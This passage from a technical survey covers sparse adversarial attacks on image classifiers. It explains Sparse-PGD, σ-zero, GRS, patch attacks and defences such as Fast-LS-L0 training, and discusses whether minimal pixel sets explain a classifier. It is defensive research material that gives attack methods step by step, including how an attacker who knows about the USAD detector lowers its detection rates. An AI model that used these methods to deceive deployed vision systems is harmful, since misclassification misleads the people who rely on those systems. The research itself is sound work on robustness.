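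Under L2 and L∞ limits, researchers had traced this failure to perturbations of the wrong size. To test that explanation for sparse attacks, Zhong and colleagues scaled down the one-step perturbations. The model classified 77.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, 69.1% with perturbations at a fifth of their size, and 90.4% with perturbations at full size. Accuracy at every scale stayed far above the 0.0% under the combined attack, so the one-step attack was mainly choosing the wrong pixels. Training with a budget of 120 pixels did not prevent the collapse and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 32.5%.

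The researchers also blame the shape of the training loss. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are two nearby settings of the network, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the worst perturbations for each, they bound the change in the training gradient by an expression of the form

$$A\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + B\,\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + C$$

The first term shrinks to zero as the settings get closer, but the second may not, because a tiny update can make a completely different set of pixels the worst one. Two perturbations of 120 colour pixels with no pixel in common can be up to $\sqrt{720} \approx 26.8$ apart in straight-line distance. Under common training limits for CIFAR-10, the maximum distance is about 6.9 for L1, 3.5 for L∞ and 1 for L2.

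Measurements of curvature also show that the loss is rougher in sparse training, even with a budget of one pixel. The distance between perturbations cannot fully explain this, since two one-pixel perturbations are at most 2.4 apart, less than the maximum under the L∞ limit. The number of attack steps isn't the whole cause of the collapse either, since twenty-step training also overfits unless each attack stops as soon as the classifier's answer is wrong.

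Their remedy, Fast-LS-L0, smooths the loss. It replaces fixed labels with soft ones based on the model's own predictions, mixes the loss on attacked pictures with the loss on unaltered ones, and adds random noise to the training pictures. Soft labels matter most. Adding them to plain one-step training raised accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 29.3%, whereas mixing the losses raised it only to 2.6%.

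The full method reached 63.0% after 50 minutes of training, and the 20-step version with the same additions reached 65.5% after more than five hours. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 82.5%, down from 89.8% for the original 20-step model with TRADES. The gap between gradient attacks and random search also narrowed. Sparse-PGD left 67% to 68% of the pictures correctly classified and Sparse-RS left 65.4%, so there was probably less gradient masking.

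### Groups and patches

Stickers and dirt cover connected areas rather than scattered pixels. The journal version of Sparse-PGD, accepted in November 2025, handles them by scoring positions instead of individual pixels. The attack places a fixed pattern, such as a 3 × 3 square, a star or a letter, at each of the highest-scoring positions, and the covered pixels form the mask. It updates a position's score by adding up the mask gradients of all the pixels the pattern would cover there. The same method works for rows and columns, and with a one-pixel pattern it is the same as the original attack.

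Overlapping patterns can waste part of the budget. A 1 × 3 pattern fits in three positions in a strip of five pixels, and the first and last positions together cover the whole strip. Adding the middle one covers no new pixels but counts as a third group. Zhong and Liu found little waste in practice with fewer than five patches.

Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin (2024), in *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information*, also optimise the positions and colours of several patches together, but they start with a perturbation of the whole picture and remove pixels from it. They estimate how useful each pixel is from the average loss over random masks that include it, then trim the perturbation in stages, in one example to 32,768 pixels, then 8,192, then 224. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's removal attack, the trimming needs only the loss, not its gradient.

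The patch results also expose a weakness in the tests with scattered pixels. Zhong and Liu trained a model on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, to resist scattered changes. The combined attack left 61.2% of the pictures correctly classified when it could change 200 free pixels, but only 10.0% when it was limited to two 10 × 10 patches. Two such patches cover at most 200 pixels, so an attacker with 200 free pixels could have made the same changes. The model's true accuracy against 200 free pixels is therefore at most about 10%, and the search over free pixels must have missed solutions for about half the pictures.

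On CIFAR-10, the gap is smaller for the Sparse-PGD model with TRADES. It classifies 61.7% of images correctly against 20 free pixels and 46.7% against two 3 × 3 patches, which cover at most 18 pixels. The patch searches used steps a twentieth as long, which may partly explain why they did better. Fast-LS-L0 has no comparable patch results, so its 63.0% could also be too high.

Training on the patches themselves raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy against two 3 × 3 patches from 46.7% to 72.3%.

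### Detecting sparse attacks in batches

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and look for signs of an attack. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a test that compares a batch of incoming pictures with a reference set of unaltered ones. The test uses the classifier's internal features, which are the numbers in the layer before the logits. It combines how widely these features spread across the batch with how much each picture's features vary when the test adds slight random noise to the picture. It raises a false alarm on at most 5% of clean batches.

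Sparse-PGD altered CIFAR-10 pictures at budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. The combined test detected every batch of 50 altered pictures at all four budgets, and so did the spread measurement alone.

The attacker in these sparse tests did not know about the detector and used Sparse-PGD only to change the classifier's answer, not to keep the features looking normal. Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector, but only with small L∞ changes to every value. That attacker maximised the classifier's loss minus the detection score. With batches of 10 pictures, this reduced detection from 100% to 81.8% for the combined test and from 100% to 18.6% for the spread measurement alone. The combined test again detected every batch when batches had 30 or more pictures.

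A sparse attacker could make the same adjustment, since Sparse-PGD works with any loss that has a gradient. The attacker could also hide altered pictures among normal ones. The combined test detected only 35% of batches in which 40 of the 50 pictures were clean, even though the attacker, who used L∞ changes, was not trying to evade it. An alarm also applies to the whole batch, so the defender still has to find out which pictures, if any, are altered.

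## A smooth stand-in for the pixel count in σ-zero

Sparse-PGD needs a pixel budget before it starts. σ-zero, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, looks for the smallest change that works, so it has the minimum-norm form. It is untargeted, needs white-box access and counts single colour values, not pixels. It solves

$$\min_\delta \; \ell(x+\delta) + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

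where $d$ is the number of colour values. The loss $\ell$ equals the margin plus 1 while the answer is correct, and 0 once it is wrong. The sum replaces the L0 count with something that has a usable gradient.

### Counting small changes as fractions

In an exact count, an entry contributes 0 if it is unchanged and 1 otherwise. That is the square of its sign, and σ-zero approximates the sign by $\delta_i / \sqrt{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$. The constant σ determines how sharply the contribution rises from 0 to 1. At the attack's usual setting of σ = 0.001, it rises as follows:

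| Change to a value | Contribution to the sum | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.47 | 16.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| 0.003 | 0.009 | 5.9 |

Minimising this sum does not give a sparse perturbation. Close to zero, each contribution is roughly $\delta_i^2/\sigma$, like an L2 penalty. Its slope fades as the change shrinks, so nothing pushes the change all the way to zero. Tiny changes also add little to the sum. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.003 adds only about 27, less than 30 changes of 0.5 would. A smaller σ would make tiny changes add more, but it would also flatten the slope for large changes even further.

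σ-zero therefore adds a threshold $\tau$. After every step, it resets any entry smaller than $\tau$ to exactly zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the answer is wrong and falls while it is correct.

### One full iteration

The attack starts from the unaltered picture with a step size $\eta$ of 1 and normally runs for 1,000 iterations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss plus the penalty.
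2. Divide the gradient by its largest entry in absolute value, so that this entry becomes 1 or −1.
3. Move the perturbation against the scaled gradient by $\eta$ times its entries, and clip the picture to the valid range.
4. Reset every entry smaller than $\tau$ to zero.
5. Reduce $\eta$ slightly, following a cosine curve.
6. Raise $\tau$ by $0.01\eta$ if the answer is now wrong, or lower it by the same amount if it is correct.
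7. Save the perturbation if the answer is wrong and fewer values differ than in the best one so far.

The first iteration on the four-pixel picture from the first section looks like this:

| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scaled gradient | 1 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Proposed change | −1 | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| After clipping | −0.4 | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
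| After thresholding | −0.4 | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |

The penalty does not affect this first gradient because its slope is zero where nothing has changed. The score falls from 1.5 to −1.37, so the attack saves a three-pixel solution and raises the threshold to about 0.31.

### Switching between two goals

Once the answer is wrong, the loss is zero and flat, so the gradient comes entirely from the penalty and the attack shrinks the perturbation. If this makes the answer correct again, the loss has a slope again and pushes the picture back across the boundary, possibly by changing different values. While the answer is correct, the penalty has little influence because it is divided by $d$. On a CIFAR-10 picture, its slope with respect to any one value never exceeds 0.007.

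Such small slopes would hardly move the perturbation in the shrinking phase, but step 2 scales them up. For changes well above 0.03, the penalty's slope is close to $2\sigma/|\delta_i|^3$, so a change half as large has a slope about eight times as steep. The smallest remaining changes shrink fastest and drop below the threshold first.

Suppose the attack has darkened pixel 1 by 0.4 and brightened pixel 2 by 0.8, and the step size has fallen to 0.3. Pixel 1 has the smaller change, so that change shrinks by the full 0.3, to −0.1, and the threshold resets it to zero. Pixel 2's change shrinks only to +0.76. The score is now −0.02, and the classifier's answer is still wrong with one pixel changed. SparseFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack both kept pixel 1 because of its large weight, and so changed two pixels.

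With a step size of 1, pixel 1 would have gone from −0.4 to +0.6, which would have raised the score and made the answer correct again.

### Which parts do the work

Cinà and colleagues tested the attack with parts removed on two CIFAR-10 models trained against L1 attacks. Their table labels these as two other models, but the figures match the ones named here. The numbers are median counts of changed colour values.

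| Version | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 32 | 20 |
| Threshold fixed at 0.3 | 32 | 21 |
| No gradient scaling | 65 | 46 |
| Fixed threshold, no scaling | 505 | 144 |
| No threshold | 3,070 | 3,068 |

Without a threshold, the attack changes almost all of the 3,072 values, as the shape of the penalty suggests. But moving the threshold during the attack works only slightly better than keeping it fixed, as long as the attack scales its gradients. All the versions tested use the smooth count, so it is unclear how well the threshold would work without it, or how much of the attack's success comes from the smooth count, its best-known part.

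The exact settings of σ-zero matter little. In Cinà and colleagues' tests on 1,000 pictures per model, the median stayed between 12 and 14 on one CIFAR-10 model for values of σ from 0.1 to 0.0000001 and starting thresholds from 0 to 0.5. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18, it stayed between 5 and 7. An attacker therefore does not have to tune σ-zero for each new network, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack needs its constant $c$ tuned for each picture.

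### Two rivals, FMN and Brendel-Bethge

The main experiments compared σ-zero with 11 other attacks on 18 models across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Two minimum-norm attacks came closest to σ-zero, one in speed and the other in sparsity.

FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack that Maura Pintor and co-authors introduced in 2021, works with several measures of the size of a change to an image. Its L0 form takes a gradient step and then keeps only the largest changes, up to a limit on their number. It lowers the limit while the classifier's answer is wrong and raises it while the answer is correct. Each step takes little computation, but the largest changes are not always the most useful.

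The Brendel-Bethge attack, from 2019, starts on the other side of the boundary between the classes, with a picture far from the original that the classifier already gets wrong. It then follows the boundary towards the original. Each step requires solving a small optimisation problem, which takes much longer than a gradient step. The attack also depends on finding a suitable starting picture. With its default starting method, it succeeded on only 14.7% of the pictures for one CIFAR-10 model, but it always succeeded when Cinà and colleagues supplied a misclassified starting picture. The table uses the version with supplied starting pictures and gives the median number of changed colour values and the average time per picture.

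| Model | σ-zero | Brendel-Bethge | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 values, 0.74 s | 7 values, 4.6 s | 7 values, 0.60 s |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 11 values, 0.73 s | 16 values, 4.7 s | 26 values, 0.59 s |
| CIFAR-10, L1-trained | 32 values, 0.43 s | 34 values, 5.3 s | 52 values, 0.24 s |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 values, 1.2 s | 7 values, 232 s | 12 values, 0.73 s |
| ImageNet, L∞-trained XCiT | 23 values, 5.7 s | 31 values, 178 s | 58 values, 4.3 s |

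XCiT is a vision transformer, and the other models in the table are convolutional networks. σ-zero had the lowest median on 16 of the 18 models. On the other two, both for ImageNet, every attack had a median of zero because the researchers give a count of zero to any picture that the model misclassifies before the attack. This rule also lowers the other medians, so the typical correctly classified picture needs more changes than the median shown.

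σ-zero was nearly 200 times as fast as Brendel-Bethge on the ordinary ResNet-18, and slightly slower than FMN throughout. Its lead over Brendel-Bethge in sparsity depends on having enough iterations. With 100 instead of 1,000, Brendel-Bethge found smaller sets on several models, for example a median of 37 values against 43 on the L1-trained model in the table. It still took ten times as long.

The short runs also exposed a weakness in FMN. After 100 iterations, σ-zero succeeded on every picture, while FMN succeeded on 68% for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 47.5% for XCiT. The number of changed values was unlimited, so these failures were due to the attack rather than the classifier's robustness.

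### Results at fixed budgets

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with PGD-L0, Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD, which all need a budget. σ-zero stopped as soon as it found a solution within that budget. The gradient attacks had 1,000 steps, and Sparse-RS had 2,000 queries because it computes no gradients. The table shows each attack's success rate, and for Sparse-PGD it shows the rate of the better version.

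| Model | Budget in values | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 24 | 77.1% | 66.4% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10, second L1-trained model | 50 | 82.7% | 84.6% | 63.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 100 | 99.7% | 95.4% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet, L∞-trained XCiT | 100 | 78.8% | 66.3% | 45.9% |

The σ-zero paper reports that its attack won in 17 of 18 configurations. The exception is the second L1-trained model, where Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient did slightly better at all three budgets. The tally is slightly generous, because on four other models Sparse-RS or Sparse-PGD beat σ-zero at the smallest budget of 24 values, though always by less than one percentage point.

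More computation narrows the gap on CIFAR-10. With 5,000 steps for σ-zero and 10,000 queries for Sparse-RS, Sparse-RS overtook σ-zero on the L∞-trained model at 24 values, 82.9% to 80.9%. On XCiT, σ-zero kept a clear lead, with 77.3% against 66.2% for Sparse-PGD and 48.8% for Sparse-RS.

### Why the counts do not transfer to pixels

A median of 11 changed values could mean anything from 4 to 11 pixels, so σ-zero's figures cannot be compared directly with CornerSearch's median of 2 pixels or SparseFool's 11. Counting values instead of pixels also affects which solution an attack selects. If one solution alters 6 values in 6 pixels and another alters 9 values in 3 pixels, σ-zero returns the first.

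The smooth count could work with pixels too, for example by replacing $\delta_i^2$ with the sum of the squared changes to a pixel's three channels, so that the whole pixel contributes at most 1. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* uses a related smoothed count for possibly overlapping groups of values. Its algorithm provably converges to a stationary point, where small moves no longer improve the objective, but that point may not have the fewest changed pixels.

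### Scoring attacks against the best known result

Most papers choose their own models, budgets and competing attacks, so a new attack usually comes out best in its own paper. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 attack implementations under common rules, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per picture. If an attack needed a budget, the search for the smallest one that worked counted towards the same limit.

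Their measure, optimality, compares an attack with an imaginary best attack that takes the smallest successful change any tested attack found for each picture. For each attack, they plot the model's accuracy against the budget and measure the area under the curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, the budget at which the best attack fools the model on every picture. If $\rho$ is the accuracy on unaltered pictures, the score is

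$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Suppose the best known counts for three correctly classified pictures are 2, 6 and 10, and an attack needs 4, 7 and 15. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 10, the area is 7 for the attack and 6 for the best known counts, and the score is 3/4, or 75%.

A single difficult picture can raise this score a lot. If a fourth picture needs at least 100 changes, $\varepsilon_0$ becomes 100 and the same attack scores 97%, although it does no better on the first three. Attacks with high scores can therefore still differ considerably on typical pictures.

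For L0, the average scores were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, five models | ImageNet, four models |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| VFGA | 80.2% | 71.2% |
| PGD-L0 | 66.7% | 39.2% |
| PDPGD | 39.3% | 53.6% |

VFGA adds random changes to selected values, and PDPGD uses a relaxation of the count. FMN came second on CIFAR-10 with 85.3%. σ-zero's score of 98.4% means it almost always matched the smallest change found by any tested attack, but that change may still be far from the true minimum. The L0 comparison included only six implementations of five attacks and left out Sparse-RS, Sparse-PGD and Brendel-Bethge. Three of the researchers behind the benchmark also worked on σ-zero, though the code is public and others can add attacks.

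The benchmark's most practical finding is that an attack's results can depend on which library implements it. FMN's L0 version crashed in Foolbox, a widely used library. An L1 attack that scored 90.9% in its original implementation scored about 26% in another library, whose default of five random restarts used up the allowed passes. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise testers to check an implementation before relying on it, and list σ-zero among the few attacks that did consistently well.

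### A stronger attack at fixed pixel budgets

The gradient-guided version of Sparse-RS in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), beat σ-zero on most of the models tested when the budget was a number of pixels. Each step works as follows:

1. Predict how much each unused pixel would lower the margin and how much each chosen pixel contributes now.
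2. Draw pixels to add and to drop at random, favouring those with better predictions.
3. Set each new pixel to the extreme colour that the gradient's signs indicate.
4. Keep the swap only if the true margin falls.
5. If it does not fall, avoid proposing the same pixels again until some other swap succeeds.

When adding pixels, the draw only mildly favours those with better predicted results, because these predictions are unreliable. If one unused pixel's score is four standard deviations above another's, GRS is about 2.7 times as likely to add it as the other. Predictions about removals are often more accurate, so the same difference makes a chosen pixel about 55 times as likely to be dropped. Step 4 matters most, since without it 9 to 29 percentage points more of the pictures stayed correctly classified.

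The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures still classified correctly after 10,000 steps with a budget of 50 pixels. "Combined" is Sparse-AutoAttack, the ensemble from the previous section.

| Model | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-RS | Combined | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 5.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-18, L∞-trained | 5.5 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
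| ResNet-50, L∞-trained (Salman) | 8.1 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained (Wong) | 6.9 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| XCiT, L∞-trained | 37.2 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

σ-zero and GRS are statistically level on the two L∞-trained ResNet-50 models. On CIFAR-10 the difference is much larger. With 20 pixels, σ-zero left 19% to 37% of the pictures correctly classified on nine models hardened against L2 or L∞ attacks, and GRS left 3% to 12%.

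This comparison puts σ-zero at a disadvantage because it ran without a budget and minimised the number of changed colour values, but succeeded only if its answer changed few enough pixels. On XCiT, the choice of unit may have reversed the ranking of σ-zero and Sparse-PGD. Sparse-PGD did better at 50 pixels, whereas σ-zero did better in its own paper's tests at 150 colour values, the most that 50 pixels can contain. The two studies also used different numbers of steps. A fair test would have σ-zero minimise the number of changed pixels, or give GRS a budget of individual colour values.

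GRS also misses solutions that other attacks find. On XCiT it left 26.4% of the pictures correctly classified, and adding the combined attack's successes reduced this to 23.4%. However, GRS is much faster, taking 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 pictures on CIFAR-10, compared with 527 to 699 seconds for the three attacks in the ensemble.

### Transformers and vision-language models

XCiT was the hardest ImageNet model to fool in both studies. Its transformer design may not be the reason, because XCiT also differs from the convolutional networks in its training and its accuracy on unaltered pictures. XCiT's attention mechanism relates feature channels to one another, while more common transformers relate patches of the picture, so results for XCiT may not carry over to them.

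There is little L0 evidence for those designs. Duhme and colleagues attacked standard vision transformers, but their attacks do not minimise the number of changed pixels. Morshed and colleagues call for one-pixel tests of convolutional networks and transformers under identical settings, to find out whether dividing an image into patches makes a model more robust or only moves its weak points.

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text together, have had even less testing. The closest 2026 study is *XSPA*, which changes only pixels on a fixed X across the picture. It attacked four CLIP-type encoders, which match pictures with written descriptions, and six vision-language models, disrupting classification, captioning and question answering. Because the X fixes the positions in advance, the attack cannot show how few pixels would be enough. No published 2026 study appears to have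 searched for the smallest set of pixels that changes a vision-language model's answer.

Part of that gap would be easy to close. A CLIP encoder that sorts pictures into a list of labels computes a score for each label, so σ-zero or GRS could attack it without modification. Captions and free-form answers are harder because the researcher must first decide which differences in wording count as a changed answer.

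## Whether the changed pixels explain the classifier

One reason to look for the fewest pixels that change a classifier's answer is that they may show what the classifier relies on. However, a successful attack shows only that certain new values at those positions change the answer, not that the original values supported it. If changing seven pixels turns "dog" into "cat", the classifier did not necessarily recognise the dog by those seven pixels.

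### Sensitive, important and sufficient pixels

Relying on a pixel can mean at least three things:

- A set of pixels is sensitive if giving them new values can change the answer. Sparse attacks look for small sensitive sets.
- A pixel is important if removing its content lowers the confidence.
- A set of pixels is sufficient if keeping their values fixed preserves the answer, whatever the other pixels do.

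In the four-pixel picture from the first section, whitening pixel 2 flips the answer, so pixel 2 is a sensitive set by itself. Yet its original value counts against the original answer, lowering the score by 0.4, while pixel 1 contributes 1.2 to the total of 1.5. The attack keeps all the evidence for the original class and adds stronger evidence for the other class.

Whether a pixel is important depends on what replaces it. The original confidence is 82%.

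| Pixel | Contribution to the score | Confidence with the pixel black | Confidence with the pixel mid-grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 57% | 86% |
| 2 | −0.4 | 87% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 73% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 78% | 82% |

If removing a pixel means blackening it, pixel 1 is the most important and removing pixel 2 raises the confidence. If it means setting the pixel to mid-grey, only pixel 2 is important. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) argue that the meaning of an explanation depends on how it varies the picture. They also point out that the gradient cannot measure importance for a linear classifier, because it is the list of weights, which is the same for every picture.

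Pixels 1 and 2 together are sufficient, because the other two can lower the score by at most 0.75. Pixels 2 and 3 are also sufficient, because the other two can lower it by at most 1.45. The two minimal sensitive sets are pixel 2 alone and pixels 1 and 3 together. Each sufficient set contains at least one pixel from each sensitive set, because otherwise an attacker could flip the answer by changing only pixels outside the sufficient set.

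*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the general rule that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every minimal sensitive set. The same holds with the two kinds swapped. A pixel therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal sensitive set. Pixel 4 belongs to no minimal set of either kind. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) proves the special case that a pixel that can flip the answer alone belongs to every sufficient set, as pixel 2 does here.

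A successful attack therefore shows that any set of pixels that guarantees the classifier's answer must include at least one of the changed pixels, even if the attack did not find the smallest set. But this kind of guarantee is very demanding. In vulnerable CIFAR-10 pictures, Zhao and colleagues found about 40 pixels that could each change the answer alone. Every set that guarantees the answer for such a picture must contain all of them, whether or not the network used them to recognise the object.

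### Several smallest sets

Changing any one of those 40 or so pixels is an equally small solution, and a single run of the ordinary one-pixel attack returns only one of these solutions.

The smallest set also depends on how much each pixel may change. If no pixel in the four-pixel picture may change by more than 0.4, pixel 2 can no longer flip the answer alone. The smallest sets are then {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Pixel 1 is in both, although it was not in the smallest set when pixels could take any valid value.

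*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) therefore define both sensitive and sufficient sets relative to a limit on the size of the change. The overlap rule still holds for any limit. With the cap of 0.4, pixel 1 alone is sufficient, because the other three can lower the score by only 1.4, which is too little to change the answer. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* interprets such a set as a reason why no adversarial example exists within the limit as long as the pixels in the set keep their values.

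### Obscuring and leading changes

Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, designed an attack specifically for interpretation. They argue that earlier sparse attacks changed too many pixels to show how the changes misled a network. Their attack has three steps:

1. Run I-FGSM, which changes almost every colour value slightly by taking small steps along the signs of the gradient. This gives a dense perturbation $\delta$.
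2. Give each colour value a weight $w_j$, and choose the weights to minimise the loss for a wrong class plus a price $\lambda$ for each positive weight.
3. Discard the values whose weights fall below a threshold, and enlarge the remaining changes.

Since the count of positive weights has no useful slope, Lin and colleagues substitute a narrow bell curve for the slope:

$$q_a(w) = \frac{1}{|a|\sqrt{\pi}}\, e^{-(w/a)^2}$$

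A smaller $a$ makes the curve narrower and the changes sparser, but slows the search. They use $a = 0.1$.

In step 3, a value $x_j$ can move by at most the smaller of $x_j$ and $1 - x_j$. This limit satisfies the box constraint but is stricter than necessary. A value of 0.2 can rise only to 0.4, so the attack could not whiten pixel 2 in the four-pixel picture and would have to change at least two pixels.

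In untargeted tests, the attack always succeeded and changed an average of 44 entries on CIFAR-10 and 57 on ImageNet. The next-best attacks that also always succeeded changed 52 and 164. Lin and colleagues call these entries pixels, but they report 44 as 1.45% of the image, which fits a total of 3,072 colour values rather than 1,024 pixels. They did not test σ-zero, which changed a median of 5 values on a different CIFAR-10 network.

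They divide the changes into "obscuring noise", which covers features of the true class, and "leading noise", which adds features of the wrong one. Their evidence is two pictures, a candle that VGG-16 classifies as toilet tissue after the attack and a canoe that ResNet-50 classifies as a wing. They compare heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions contributing most to a class's score. In the candle picture, they identify changes over the wick as obscuring and changes within the shape of the toilet tissue as leading.

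The two categories follow partly from the definition of the margin. Any successful attack must lower the correct class's logit relative to another's, so it has to reduce the first, raise the second, or both. The new claim is that separate groups of pixels, at recognisable places in the image, have these two effects. Restoring one group at a time and recording both logits would test this directly.

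The heat maps are weaker evidence because they are for different classes before and after the attack. The map for "toilet tissue" might differ from the one for "candle" even on the unaltered picture. Lin and colleagues do not show that comparison.

### Clustered changes as counterfactuals

Scattered pixels are hard to interpret even when there are few of them. ATOS, the attack in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, can instead favour changes that form connected regions. It minimises

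$$\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta, t) + \lambda_s \sum_b \left(1 - e^{-\|\delta_{G_b}\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)}\right) + \lambda_\infty\, r_\infty(\delta)$$

subject to the box constraint. The first term is minus the logarithm of the probability of the wrong class $t$. In untargeted attacks, $t$ is whichever wrong class is most probable at that step. The sum is a smooth count of the groups $G_b$ that contain a change, and $r_\infty$ is a smooth approximation of the largest change. The constant σ starts large and shrinks in stages, which brings the sum closer to an exact count.

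For clustered attacks, the groups are overlapping square windows. On CIFAR-10 they measure 4 × 4 pixels and start at every possible position, so a changed pixel away from the border lies in 16 of them. Two such pixels lie in 32 windows in total if they are far apart but only 20 if they are side by side, so placing changes together adds less to the objective.

The table compares clustered attacks with versions in which each group is a single colour value or a single pixel. It gives averages for untargeted attacks, all of which had a 100% success rate.

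| Network | Grouping by value | Grouping by pixel | Overlapping windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 14 values in 10 pixels | 18 values in 6 pixels | 15 pixels |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 141 values in 131 pixels | 256 values in 98 pixels | 666 pixels |
| ImageNet, ViT-S16 | 371 values in 283 pixels | 605 values in 211 pixels | 860 pixels |

A connected region is easier to interpret, but clustering needs 2.5 to 7 times as many pixels as the pixel version. The pixel version did not always find the smallest set, since PGD-L0 needed fewer pixels on ViT-S16, only 170.

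The paper also measures how well the changes match the network's saliency map, which scores pixels by their derivatives as JSMA does. If $B$ is a mask of the pixels that score above a threshold, the interpretability score is

$$\mathrm{IS} = \frac{\|B \odot \delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

If four of five equal changes lie inside the mask, the score is $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89. ATOS scored higher than StrAttack, an earlier group-sparse attack, and about the same as the homotopy attack on CIFAR-10. But ATOS and the saliency map both use gradients of the same network, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the pixels matter.

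The paper's more interesting claim is that clustered changes can serve as counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to be different for the classifier to give another answer. The paper tests this on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, a ConvNeXt and a Swin transformer. The examples use two pictures, attacked with and without a chosen target class. ATOS succeeded every time, and its changes resembled parts of the new class. StrAttack also succeeded, but some of its changes had no visible meaning. Two untargeted attacks, one on each network, changed the answer to "snail", but ATOS altered the picture differently for each network.

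On ordinary networks, the changes lay only partly on the object and meant little to a person. The researchers attribute this to the networks' reliance on noise-like patterns. That is plausible, but their evidence is a set of example pictures, and they did not ask people to judge whether the changes were meaningful. Even when the changed pixels look convincingly like a snail shell, they show what makes the network answer "snail", which may not reveal how it recognised the original object.

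### How one pixel's effect spreads

*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* looks inside the network for an explanation. Each convolutional layer produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the picture each of its filters responds. The study's propagation maps subtract the altered picture's feature maps from the original's and take the largest difference at each position:

$$PM_i = \max_k \left(FM_{i,k} - FM_{i,k}^{\text{adv}}\right)$$

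Here $i$ is the layer and $k$ the filter. Another version averages over the filters.

In a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the effect of a successful one-pixel change started small and local, then spread through the deeper layers. In the study's example, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last map. But some failed changes spread just as strongly. One of them lowered the confidence from 99% to 52%, and another only from 100% to 99%. The average maps for 318 successful and 682 failed attacks were very similar, except that the failed changes tended to lie farther from the centre of the picture. The spread therefore shows how one pixel can affect the output, but doesn't explain why only some changes flip the answer.

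Moving successful changes to other pixels was more informative. On ResNet, the same change worked at 31.3% of randomly chosen adjacent pixels but at only 3.1% of pixels chosen at random from the whole picture. On LeNet, the rates were 33.1% and 4.9%. The study concludes that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the areas of the picture that feed particular units, and that neighbouring pixels are equally vulnerable. The second claim is too strong, since moving the change by one pixel made it fail about two times in three. The exact position still matters, but the region around a changed pixel seems to be a better guide to the network than the pixel alone.

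### Masks that delete instead of change

Fong and Vedaldi's method resembles a sparse attack, but it can only delete content. It learns a mask $m$ with values from 0 (deleted) to 1 (kept), and deletion means blurring or replacing a region with noise or a constant colour. Their "deletion game" looks for a small region whose removal lowers the score $f_c$ of class $c$:

$$\min_m \; \lambda\|1-m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

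Here $\Phi(x;m)$ is the picture after deletion. The deletion game is used to find important pixels, and the "preservation game" to find a small region that is sufficient to keep the score high. Both use the L1 norm in place of a pixel count.

A search restricted to deletion can still find adversarial solutions. In one example, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it created sharp patterns in the sky instead of deleting a pole. Fong and Vedaldi therefore use blur, learn the mask at low resolution, penalise jagged edges and shift the mask slightly at random during the search. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes these measures as ways to prevent adversarial solutions. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) fixes the mask's area and smoothness, then looks for the smallest area that produces a chosen response.

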